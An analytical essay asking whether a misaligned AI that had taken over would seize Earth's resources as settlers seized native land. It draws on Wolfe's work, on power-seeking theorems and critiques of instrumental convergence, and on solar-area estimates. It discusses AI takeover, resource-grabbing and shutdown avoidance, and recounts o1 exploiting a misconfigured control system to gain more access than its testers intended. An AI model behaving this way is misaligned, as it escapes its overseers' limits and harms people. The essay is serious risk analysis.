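# Would a misaligned AI take the Earth's resources as settlers took land?

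## What settlers wanted land for, and why AI is compared with them

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, settlers from Europe and their descendants spread across North America and Australia. They wanted the land for farms, cotton fields and sheep runs, and had little use for the people already living there. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that a future AI with its own goals and enough power to pursue them would similarly want the Earth's matter, energy and surface, and that humans would be in its way.

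Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the comparison in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), a response to people who hope humanity could trade with a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, accepts the textbook result that a stronger and a weaker party can both gain from trade. But he argues that this result did not guarantee Europeans more wealth from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

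Those who disagree reply that AI has no appetite for resources. Scarcity and competition for territory drove colonial conquest, they argue, whereas a computer program does not eat or farm, and it does nothing until somebody gives it an instruction, so the only goals involved are human ones. This fairly describes a program that waits for questions, but Yudkowsky's claim is about a system that already has goals and is looking for the most efficient way to reach them. Such a system would not need to be hungry to take resources. Most of the graziers who took land in Australia were not hungry either, and wanted it to grow wool for the mills of Yorkshire.

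### Settlers and other colonisers

In settler colonialism, newcomers come to stay and replace the existing society on its land. Australia is the usual example. In exploitation colonialism, a foreign power rules a population to profit from its labour, taxes or trade, as Britain did in India. *Settler colonial studies* (Schayegh, 2024), a historian's survey of the field, reports that its scholars think the two have different logics: in exploitation colonialism the colonisers exploit native labour, while settlers conquer native land and try to eliminate and replace the people on it.

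The practical difference is that a colonial government living off the natives' taxes and work loses income if they die or run away, whereas a settler who wants their valley for sheep does not.

### Wolfe's argument about land

Patrick Wolfe's *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) is the most cited account of the settler case. Wolfe argues that because people need land to live, a contest for land easily becomes a contest for life. Settlers gave many reasons for dispossessing native peoples, including race, religion and the natives' supposed lack of civilisation, but Wolfe argues that their main motive was access to territory: "territoriality is settler colonialism's specific, irreducible element." On his account, staying at home was enough to bring native people into conflict with settlers, whatever they believed.

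Wolfe uses the term "logic of elimination" for the tendency of settler societies to remove native peoples as holders of land. Killing is one way to do that. Settler governments also expelled native peoples, confined them, took their children, sent them to boarding schools, made them citizens, and broke up communal land into private plots that white buyers could acquire. In the United States, this last method transferred land faster than military force had. Each of these policies left fewer people able to claim the land as a people. Wolfe therefore describes settler colonialism as "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal." He also insists that "invasion is a structure not an event," because the settlers stay and the pressure on native land continues after the fighting stops.

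Elimination, in Wolfe's sense, can leave people alive, as it did with the Choctaw of Mississippi. In the 1830s the United States government was removing them to the west, along with most other native nations of the South-East. A clause in the removal treaty let individuals stay if they became private landowners and American citizens, and thousands did. White Mississippians could tolerate Choctaw homesteaders who were free to sell their plots, but not a Choctaw nation with a territory. Anyone who uses the fate of native peoples as shorthand for human extinction is therefore claiming more than Wolfe does.

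Wolfe's best evidence comes from comparing enslaved Black people with native people in the American South. Whites ruled and despised both groups, but a child born to an enslaved mother added to the owner's wealth, while a child born to a Cherokee mother was one more person with a claim to Cherokee land. He finds the same difference in the rules of racial classification. Under the "one-drop rule", any African ancestry, however remote, made a person Black, which kept the category as large as possible. Under "blood quantum" rules, non-Indian ancestry made a person less Indian, so the category shrank with every mixed marriage.

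Wolfe (2013) notes in *The Settler Complex* that the enslaved population kept growing after slave imports stopped in 1808, because owners preserved it ("albeit not kindly"). Meanwhile, the United States expelled some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws to clear land for white settlement and cotton, and planters moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved people onto it. Racism alone cannot explain why the same society bred one group and expelled the other. The planters' interests explain it rather well, since they wanted enslaved people's labor and Native people's land.

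Being productive did not protect the Cherokee from settlers, and Georgia did not absorb them into its economy. They farmed successfully in the way white settlers did, some owned plantations and slaves, and they had written a constitution that resembled the American one. Wolfe argues from the statements and letters of Georgia's officials that this made things worse for them, because farms and a constitution showed that they intended to stay. Then prospectors found gold on Cherokee land. Soldiers drove the Cherokee west over the winter of 1838–39, and looters followed, burning the houses.

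In his sentence about labour and land, Yudkowsky draws the same contrast by comparing what the occupants can produce for the newcomer with what the newcomer can produce on the land without them.

### Where the demand came from

Settlers kept demanding more land for several reasons. Historians call this continuing demand "land hunger", whatever its source.

The most obvious use settlers had for land was farming. Wolfe points out that a farm stays where it is, feeds its owners and pays for the next farm, whereas miners move on when a seam runs out, and gold and timber aren't food. Farming also supports more people per acre than hunting does, so a farming colony can absorb immigrants, who then want farms.

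There was no shortage of immigrants. Belich, in *Replenishing the Earth*, his history of English-speaking settlement, puts the number of English-speakers at 12 million in 1780 and 200 million in 1930, a doubling roughly every 37 years. This is only a rough proxy for settlers, because it includes people who never left Britain, the descendants of enslaved Africans and many natives who had learned English. Emigration is a closer measure. Spencer (2012), reviewing Belich in *Power through the People*, gives an estimate of 23 million people who left the British Isles between 1789 and 1914, most of them for the settler colonies and the United States. Even so, the population at home grew from 16 million to 45 million over the same period.

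Export markets mattered at least as much as settlers' own need for food. Belich describes settlement as a series of booms, about twenty of them between the 1810s and the 1920s. In a typical boom, a canal or railway opened a region, money and people poured in, and the population grew exponentially for ten or fifteen years while work crews cleared farmland and built towns. The boom ended in a crash, and the settlers who stayed recovered by exporting wheat, wool and later refrigerated meat to cities such as London and New York. A family that farms to feed itself needs only a certain amount of land, but a grazier who sells wool to a distant mill has reason to keep expanding as long as the next sheep run pays for itself.

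Speculators bought land they never meant to work, hoping to sell it to the next arrivals, and so pushed the frontier ahead of settlement. Politics also drove expansion. Most immigrants had come to America to own something, and Wolfe, drawing on the legal scholar Aziz Rana, argues that a democracy of would-be owners needed a constant supply of new territory to keep its promises to them.

Rivalry with other states gave governments a further reason to want land settled. European states claimed whole regions by "discovery", chiefly to warn off other European states, but such a claim stayed theoretical until someone occupied the land, as settlers did. Wolfe gives a later example from Israel, which he counts as a settler society, though many dispute this. In 1949, Israel hurried to seize the Negev before an armistice, in an operation code-named "Fact".

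Settlers' demand for land for security and subsistence could be satisfied, at least in principle, but their demand for land for export farming and speculation had no natural end. This difference matters a great deal for the comparison with AI. In the United States, demand continued after the land ran out. By the later nineteenth century, the frontier moving west had met the one moving back from the Pacific, leaving nowhere to send displaced Native Americans, and settlers continued to take land on the reservations.

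### What historians object to

Historians have found many problems with this account. The first is that settlers did use native workers. Kenya's settler state got labour through Kikuyu leaders who forced their own people to work. Large Jewish farmers in Palestine before 1948 employed tens of thousands of Arabs, which annoyed the labour Zionists. Wolfe himself concedes that settlers used native labour in the Andean silver mines and in the Australian cattle industry, which still employed Aboriginal stockmen in 1966, when stockmen in the Northern Territory went on strike for equal pay.

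Wolfe's answer is that colonists generally tried native labour first and then gave it up. Epidemics killed many of the workers, and the survivors could escape because they knew the country and had relatives in it. Settlers also could not easily get rid of a people they depended on. Wolfe names Fiji as a place where native society managed to accommodate the newcomers, though "hardly unscathed." Colonists there dismissed Fijians as unfit for work and brought in indentured labourers from South Asia. Yet other colonists shipped Fijians to the sugar plantations of Queensland, where they worked well and were in demand because planters did not want to rely on local Aboriginal people. In Queensland the Fijians were far from home and had no claim to the land, and it seems that this, more than skill, decided whether settlers had a use for someone.

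Settler colonial studies also has a less visible problem in how it chooses its cases. Schayegh observes that the field's leading scholars count a place as a settler colony, in principle, only if the settlers became the majority and won independence. This excludes French Algeria and Portuguese Angola, where large settler populations lived and worked much as Australians did, because the settlers eventually lost. Wolfe classed South Africa as a colony with settlers rather than a settler colony, and specialists on South Africa have objected. Of the 243 articles published in the first eleven years of the field's main journal, 84 per cent dealt with the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Palestine/Israel, and nine dealt with Algeria.

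If a colony counts as a settler colony only when the settlers have replaced the natives, then "settlers replace natives" is true by definition and can't be used to predict what will happen in other cases. A fair sample would include the colonies where newcomers took the best land, lived off native labour for a century and were then thrown out.

Schayegh also doubts that the two kinds of colonialism treated people as differently as the theory implies. German forces in South West Africa committed genocide against the Herero, Nama and San between 1904 and 1908. King Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State outright and ran it for profit on forced labour. Hundreds of thousands of people died there, perhaps millions, and managers killed workers even though they needed them. Colonial governments did make some effort to keep their labourers alive, for instance by fighting sleeping sickness,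 but Schayegh concludes that exploitation and elimination overlap, as variants of one approach to native people's bodies.

The distinction therefore works badly for sorting whole colonies into two types. Greer (2019) makes a similar criticism about North America in *Settler Colonialism and Beyond*. He finds several kinds of colonialism there over five hundred years, with settler colonialism dominant in some regions and periods and insignificant in others.

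It holds up much better as a claim about incentives. The occupants are an obstacle to newcomers who want the land and can get labour elsewhere, but newcomers who want something the occupants supply have a reason to keep them. None of the objections overturns this, and some support it. A typology of colonialism published by the American Historical Association describes colonisers who came only for a raw material, such as beaver fur or gold. They sometimes destroyed or drove off the inhabitants, but more typically depended on them as workers, guides and go-betweens, and often married among them. The comparison within the American South also still holds, since it doesn't depend on what the colony is called. The Congo shows, however, that newcomers can have a reason to keep a population without having a reason to treat its members well, or even to keep any particular one of them alive.

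### The comparison with AI

A misaligned AI is an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. An AI takeover happens when one or more misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over human affairs. The settler comparison is about what an AI would do with the planet and the people on it after a takeover, when nobody could stop it.

Writers who invoke Cortés and Pizarro are asking a different question, which is how a small force can win power over a far larger society. "AI colonialism" is a charge against today's companies. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* reports on scholars who accuse the industry of profiting from poor communities' data and cheap labour, and it says that the industry does not seek land as the conquistadors did.

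The comparison with settlers does not require the AI to hate anyone. Wolfe argues that hatred was never the settlers' main motive, and Yudkowsky's argument does not rely on it either. But we can learn much about an AI from the settlers' record only if four things are all true.

The comparison requires the AI's demand to be open-ended, meaning that no finite quantity satisfies it and more is always at least slightly better. Settler societies as a whole behaved roughly this way, though many individual farmers were content with what they had. An AI that wanted a large but fixed amount could take it and leave the rest alone.

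That demand must also be for something the occupants live on. Settlers and native peoples needed the same watered, fertile ground, and a sheep run left little room for other people to live off the land. Fur traders wanted furs, which native hunters could supply while keeping their land. It is not obvious whether an AI would be more like the settlers or the fur traders, since it has no use for topsoil or rain as such but does need energy, materials and space for its machines.

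The occupants must also be worth less to the AI than what they hold. Their worth includes everything the AI might value in people, such as their labour, knowledge, goodwill or simply being alive. Being productive did not save the Cherokee, because Georgia's planters expected to produce more on the same land with other people's labour. If an AI placed even a modest value on human survival for its own sake, people could be worth more to it than their resources, depending on how much it would have to give up.

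Finally, the taker must be unrestrained. Here the record is mixed. Wolfe notes that in North America, where Indian nations could ally with one European power against another, Europeans signed treaties that recognised their sovereignty. In Australia, Britain had no serious rival and recognised no Aboriginal right to the land. The North American treaties delayed the loss of land more than they prevented it. Once the rivals had gone, in the words of a historian Wolfe quotes, "the American right to buy always superseded the Indian right not to sell." Moral objections were not much more effective. Schayegh notes that Christian humanitarians in Britain campaigned to protect Aboriginal people through the 1830s and 1840s, while settlers were taking the land.

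## Whether an AI's demand for resources would have a limit

The graziers who took land in Australia kept wanting more because mills kept buying their wool. After a takeover, a misaligned AI would have no customers and no hunger, so an open-ended demand for resources would have to come from its goals. The usual argument for expecting such a demand, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including resources.

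### The argument for instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted." In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) accepted the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but they do it anyway because the trouble caused by not filing would get in the way of much else that they want.

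Bostrom considers an AI with some goal about the world. The goal could be almost anything, such as calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on an island, because he thinks more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He argues that matter, energy, space and time help with nearly any such goal, since mature technology could turn them into whatever the goal requires. An agent good at working out means to its ends would see this and therefore go after resources.

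Bostrom thinks an AI could easily use up more than one planet's resources on projects such as thinking faster or for longer, creating other minds, making backups and building defences. People pile up wealth largely for status, mates and influence, but he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that an AI with nobody to impress would stop once it had enough computers to run its own mind. He allows that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or for one with equally powerful rivals.

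His critics mostly grant that the AI has goals and dispute what follows from this.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the argument a mathematical basis in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). The philosopher David Thorstad explains their results and then criticises them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

Their model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move an agent from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's power in a state s is, roughly, how well it could do from there on average, given all the reward functions it might have:

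$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V* is the total discounted reward from the best available plan. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because power concerns only the future. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

A small example shows how the theorems work. Suppose an agent cares only about which state it ends up in. It can shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or go through a door and settle in either of two other states. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. In four of them the highest reward is beyond the door, so two thirds of the six possible agents avoid shutdown. With nine states beyond the door, nine tenths of the possible agents would.

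Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If two actions lead to separate sets of futures, and one set contains a copy of the other once the states are relabelled, then the action with more futures is optimal under at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states. Shutdown leads to a single unchanging state, so this result tends to count against choosing it.

The theorems are about an agent that always finds the best plan, and "most" goals means most ways of shuffling the rewards. They don't model training, so they don't give the probability that a real system ends up with a given goal. They also don't include resources or other agents. Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

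One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it, which would be an easy way to make AI safe. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would not care how many there were. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but anyone who accepts it must also give up the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive.

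This weakens the theorem more than it weakens Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on counting states. Energy helps an agent calculate pi because calculation uses energy, however many futures are open to the agent.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about trained systems by shuffling their goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more ways to shuffle his values into criminal ones. But he was never likely to have those values, and a longer list doesn't make them likelier. He argues that something similar is true of a superintelligence with decent, though imperfect, training. This is a good reason not to treat an AI's goals as a random draw. It helps less with a misaligned AI, because its training has by definition gone wrong,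 and we still don't know how far wrong it would go.

### Whether random goals favour resources

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom conflates the claim that resources would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or use your atoms for something else on the way to the shop, because that would delay the milk.

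Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could go gets a score, with no bias towards any of them, and learning one score reveals nothing about the others. He proves that in any one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. She is therefore as likely to prefer leaving a planet alone as seizing it.

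He does find that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. The first bias can be modest. In his example with three options, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

Much of this depends on what "random" means. Sia's desires range over whole histories of the world, including her own actions, so she might dislike interrupting her calculations to take over a planet. If desires like these were random, almost any behaviour would be as likely as any other. We couldn't even predict that a person with such desires would accept a pay rise. The AIs in Bostrom's examples have goals with a simple pattern, such as more digits or more paperclips, and resources help with goals like that. Gallow could fairly answer that the prediction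 then depends on the pattern, whereas Bostrom claimed to be able to predict something while knowing virtually nothing about the goal.

One-off choices also leave out the main reason to gather resources, which is to use them later. Gallow deals with sequences of choices separately, and the bias towards having more choices appears there. He insists that this isn't the same as a bias towards resources or power, although the two may overlap in particular decisions.

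Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option makes available everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. The agent is practically certain to choose an option that widens the range in every direction. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might widen the range in this way, though he admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization."

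In practice an agent usually gains some options by giving up others, and whether it benefits depends on its goals. Tarsney gives an example with ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3 in 12, with 1 in 12 for each of the rest. An "easy to please" agent, which values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0, gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 0.92 from the second. A "hard to please" agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. Each agent gets more of the kind of power it cares about from a different option, so no measure of power can predict both choices without some information about the agents' goals.

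The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that such power would tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless seeking it required great sacrifices or they could expect something very good without it.

However, an AI that has taken over already has close to absolute power over the Earth, including the power to leave it as it is. Tarsney's result is therefore a reason to expect attempts at takeover, but it is much weaker evidence about what the AI would do with the planet afterwards. He also notes that power in his sense needn't come at anyone's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept anyone's suggestion for a pizza topping, each of them has absolute power over the topping. Energy is different, because when one party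 uses a kilowatt-hour, nobody else can use it.

### From wanting more to wanting everything

The argument that an AI would take everything depends on how much it would want resources, not just on whether they would be useful to it. Thorstad makes this point by saying that he hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Misalignment alone doesn't establish that, because even an AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned.

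The comparison with settlers begins after a takeover, so it assumes that the AI was willing to take power from humans. But such an AI would not necessarily want everything it could then get. Its demand would depend on how much additional resources would further its goal.

Let x be the share of all reachable resources that the AI uses, from 0 to 1, and let V be how well this satisfies its goal, with 1 as the most it could achieve. If value is proportional to resources, as it might be for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, then half the resources give half the value. If value levels off as resources increase, most of it comes from a small share. The table includes one AI whose value levels off slowly and one whose value levels off fast, and both reach at least half their maximum value with a thousandth of the resources. The last AI in the table has a fixed target that takes a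 millionth of the resources.

| Preference | Formula | Value of half of everything | Gain from the last billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | V = x | 0.5 | 0.000000001 |
| Levels off slowly | V = x / (x + 0.001) | 0.998 | about 0.000000000001 |
| Levels off fast | V = 1 − e^(−1000x) | almost exactly 1 | above zero, but below 10^(−400) |
| Fixed target | V = 1 if x ≥ 0.000001, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

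A billionth of the Sun's light is a useful amount to ask about because the Earth intercepts about half that. The AI with the fixed target gains nothing from it, but the other three all gain something, so their demand is open-ended. Gains that level off therefore don't put a limit on demand, although people often assume they do.

An AI's demand for resources is much easier to outweigh if the value it gets from them levels off fast. For such an AI, almost any downside or competing concern would matter more than the last billionth of the resources. If value instead grows in proportion to resources, a competing concern would have to be worth at least a billionth of everything the AI could ever achieve, which is still small. Whether even a slight concern for humans would be enough is a separate question, which depends on what the AI would give up by sparing them.

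How an AI values additional resources also affects the risks it would take. Suppose an AI has half of all resources and can gamble for the rest, with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would accept, because the gamble has an expected value of 0.99 and its current share is worth 0.5. The AI whose value levels off slowly would refuse, because its current share is already worth 0.998 and the gamble has an expected value of about 0.989.

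Bostrom argues that even an AI with a fixed target might not stop using resources. He gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that it counted correctly and that each paperclip meets the specification. Each check would have some value to the AI because it would slightly reduce the remaining doubt.

The example depends on checking having no downside that the AI cares about, as Bostrom says. Suppose the AI begins with a one-in-a-million doubt and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. If each check also carries a one-in-a-billion risk of damaging a paperclip, the AI should stop after the third, because a fourth would remove slightly less risk than it added. A tiny downside is enough to end the checking, but harm to whoever was using the resources counts as one only if the AI cares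 about it.

### Deadlines, impatience and small goals

Goals can also be limited in time or space, and a firm deadline does limit demand for resources. An AI whose goal is to get milk within the hour has no use for a power station that takes a year to build, and after the hour is up it has no use for any resources.

Ordinary impatience would not limit an AI's demand for resources. Suppose an AI values each year's results 5 per cent less than the previous year's. A project that costs one unit of resources now and returns three in 20 years is just worthwhile, because the return is worth about 1.08 today. If the return takes 30 years, it is worth only 0.64, and the AI should decline. Gains in the far future are therefore worth almost nothing to the AI now, but Bostrom points out that the cost of a far-future project shrinks at the same rate as its benefits. If the 20-year project is worth starting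 today, a similar one will be worth starting in a million years.

An impatient AI would pass up some projects and favour resources it could reach quickly. For an AI built on Earth, those would mostly be on Earth, so an impatient AI could be worse for the people living here than a patient one.

Bostrom argues that even an AI that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet, would have reasons to gather resources elsewhere. It could use them to compute better ways of arranging the region or to defend it more heavily. The benefit of extra resources would fall steeply, but he expects the effort of gathering them to keep falling too, so the process might go on indefinitely. This works if the AI gives up almost nothing to get the extra resources. If the region were a single building and the resources were everybody's farmland, the argument would work only if the AI valued a very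 slight improvement in the building's defences more than any existing use of the farmland.

A goal can sound small and still create a demand for resources that has no limit. One computer could work on calculating pi, but because pi has no last digit, an AI with that goal could always use more computers to calculate more digits.

### Yudkowsky's case that demand would not stop

Yudkowsky expects at least some superintelligences to want all the sunlight they can get, and gives several reasons why AIs would not settle for a few gigawatts each. His simplest reason is that developers would not stop at an AI that wanted little. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some start-up would keep building AIs.

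Companies will surely replace an AI that does too little. But they choose systems that do useful work, and because they pay for the computers and electricity, they have strong reason to prefer a system that does the work with less. An AI that openly collected machines it didn't need would also be a failure. Companies do select for willingness to take on large tasks, and an AI that can run a company or cure a disease needs to be able to acquire and use resources on a large scale. This selection continues for as long as companies build new systems, and a contented AI doesn't stop them from building a later one that wants more.

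Yudkowsky argues that an AI that gives up easily can't solve hard problems, so training on harder and harder problems produces systems that "go hard". He compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without having any feelings about pawns. One could build a version that gave up a pawn or two when it was certain to win, but that version would be no simpler.

His main example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In one security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found a badly configured control system for the machine running the test, which gave it far more access than the testers intended. It used that access to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the text.

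This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but persistence is different from open-ended demand. Stockfish, for example, will contest a pawn to the end of a game, but after checkmate it doesn't look for another opponent or try to get a faster computer. A very persistent AI with a fixed target would be hard to stop before it reached the target, and might take anything it needed on the way. Whether it would then keep going depends on the target.

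Yudkowsky also argues that a satisficer, an AI that accepts any good enough result, could build a second AI that maximises the same goal. Doing so would give a good enough result too, so nothing in the first AI's preferences rules it out. He compares the satisficer to a lazy person who could make hard-working genies, and who might find that making them took the least effort.

This shows that a satisficer could build a maximiser, but gives little reason to think that it would. A satisficer has many acceptable plans, most of which presumably don't involve creating something more powerful than itself. But it could build a maximiser at any time, and the maximiser would have no reason to turn itself into a satisficer. If the chance of a satisficer building a maximiser were one in a thousand each year, the chance of it doing so within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. So a limit on an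 AI's demand might not last unless the AI also had some reason to keep it.

The strongest argument seems to be one he mentions almost in passing, that training may give an AI a jumble of goals, perhaps a hundred, and at least one would probably be the kind that a little more energy always helps. In the table's terms, an AI might have 99 fixed targets and one weak goal whose value is proportional to resources. Once the AI has met the targets, only the weak goal affects how it uses the remaining resources, however little that goal matters to it overall.

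Yudkowsky adds that goals without built-in limits are simpler than goals with them, which would make such a mixture more likely. That is a guess about how training works, and nobody has shown it for the systems companies build today. But a mixture of a hundred goals could also include some concern for people, and meeting that goal might require leaving them their farmland.

### What AI systems have done so far

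Experiments with simple systems have produced something like hoarding. Thorstad describes an agent from a 2022 study that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and went on chopping as fast as it could in places where this destroyed the forest. In both cases, training had rewarded gathering something useful, and the agent kept gathering it after doing so had stopped being useful.

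Thorstad thinks this is much less likely in systems trained on a broad range of human writing. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that such models understand what people mean by their instructions, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a long task, when nobody is asking it about ethics.

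In the o1 security test, a model in the middle of a task took more access than its testers had intended. But in the account Yudkowsky quotes, OpenAI says the model used that access to read the hidden text, and doesn't mention it gathering anything the task didn't call for. The model was persistent, which is different from collecting computers without limit.

One episode can't settle what a more powerful AI would want. It stood out because the model had got in where it wasn't supposed to, whereas an agent that reserved ten times the computing power it needed, with permission, might only look wasteful. Yudkowsky argues that a friend who shows no wish to rule the universe has never had the chance, so his modest habits reveal little about what he would do if he got it. Today's agents haven't had the chance either, which is a reason to be unsure about them but doesn't show that they have large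 ambitions.

### Contented settlers and growing demand

Many settlers were satisfied with the land they had, but their societies kept expanding. If every family had wanted exactly a hundred acres, and the number of families had doubled every 37 years, as the number of English-speakers did, total demand would have grown eightfold in 111 years even though no family wanted more land than before. Heirs, immigrants and distant buyers all added to the demand. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about humanity, which spread over more and more land while many individuals were happy in their huts.

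A single AI that had taken over would face none of these outside pressures. It would have no heirs or immigrants to find land for unless it chose to create them, and no buyers competing for its output. If its goal were a fixed target, the settlers' record would give no reason to expect it to keep expanding. The record is a better guide to a growing population of AIs, each of which might want only a modest amount. Software can be copied much faster than a farming family can grow. If the number of AIs doubled every year for 30 years, their total demand would grow about a billionfold, even if demand per AI stayed the same.

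## Whether an AI would need the same parts of the Earth that humans need

Settlers and native peoples fought over the same ground because they needed the same things from it. Crops and livestock do best where there is good soil and reliable water, and so do game, fish and edible plants. On the grassy plains of what is now Victoria, in south-eastern Australia, Aboriginal people dug up and ate the tubers of the murnong, or yam daisy. The sheep that arrived in the 1830s also ate murnong and trampled the soil hard, and within a few years the plant had become scarce where they grazed. Livestock fouled the waterholes, and fences later cut people off from places where they had hunted and gathered.

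Settlers could therefore ruin a people's food supply without killing anyone, and often without meaning to. According to Wolfe, people who could no longer live off the land tended either to become dependent on the settlers' economy or to raid the settlers' livestock, and settlers used the raids as an excuse for killing them.

An AI has no use for murnong or mutton, so it would harm people in the same way only if its machines occupied or spoiled the places where people get their food.

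### What machines need

A rapid expansion of factories, power plants and computers built and run by AI would need energy, metals, silicon, cooling and room to build, but not soil, food or breathable air. Many of today's data centres cool themselves by evaporating water because water is cheap, but sealed systems with fans can cool them using slightly more electricity. Rain is mostly a nuisance because moisture corrodes metal and ruins solar cells, so the driest deserts, which farmers avoided, would suit these machines very well.

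The table gives the main quantities. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts.

| Quantity | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 TW |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 121,000 TW |
| All human energy use | 20 TW |
| Energy that eight billion human bodies run on | 0.8 TW |
| Electricity for data centres, 2024 | 0.05 TW |
| All land | 149 million km² |
| Farmland, including pasture | 48 million km² |
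| Data-centre sites | 250 km² |

The figures for sunlight and human energy use follow from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). The paper puts AI's share of the world's electricity at 1.5 per cent in 2024, although the data it plots are for data centres in general. That share comes to about 50 gigawatts. The figure for bodies assumes 100 watts per person. The area of data-centre sites is a rough guess, at five square kilometres per gigawatt.

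Today's data centres occupy very little land, but powering them can take up more space than the computers do. Enough solar panels to run a one-gigawatt data centre would cover about 25 square kilometres.

Farmland, by contrast, takes up about a third of all land to supply human bodies with 0.8 TW. That is about 0.017 watts per square metre, whereas solar panels on the same ground could average about 40 watts, or 2,400 times as much. The comparison matters little to farmers, because people can't eat electricity. But settlers often claimed a right to native land on the grounds that farming fed more people per acre than hunting did. Judged the same way, by output per acre, farming is a very poor use of land for anything that runs on electricity.

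### If the power comes from panels on the ground

Damon Binder, who has a doctorate in physics and works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tries to work out how quickly a power system could reproduce itself in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series. He picks solar power because fossil fuels emit carbon dioxide and nuclear plants take a long time to build. His panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil to keep down weeds, that robots would unroll and staple to the ground.

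The film converts 25 per cent of the sunlight that falls on it. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and dirt, heat and wiring cost a fifth of the output:

$$0.25 \times 200 \times 0.8 = 40 \text{ watts per square metre}$$

At that rate, an AI could generate 20 TW, as much as humanity uses now, on 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres and would yield 360 TW. An AI with a large but fixed demand could therefore build everything it wanted in the desert, which would affect few people other than the few million who live there.

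For 1,000 TW it would need 25 million square kilometres, which is about a sixth of all land, or an area half the size of the world's farmland. For 6,000 TW it would need all land, including mountains and Antarctica, where the assumed 200 watts per square metre is far too high. These areas are underestimates, because the batteries in Binder's design lose about 45 per cent of the energy that passes through them, so supplying power at night takes extra panels.

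If the AI's power demand grew exponentially from 20 TW, its solar panels would fill the Sahara after just over four doublings and cover all the land on Earth after four more. If demand doubled every year, the panels would spread beyond the deserts onto farmland within a few years.

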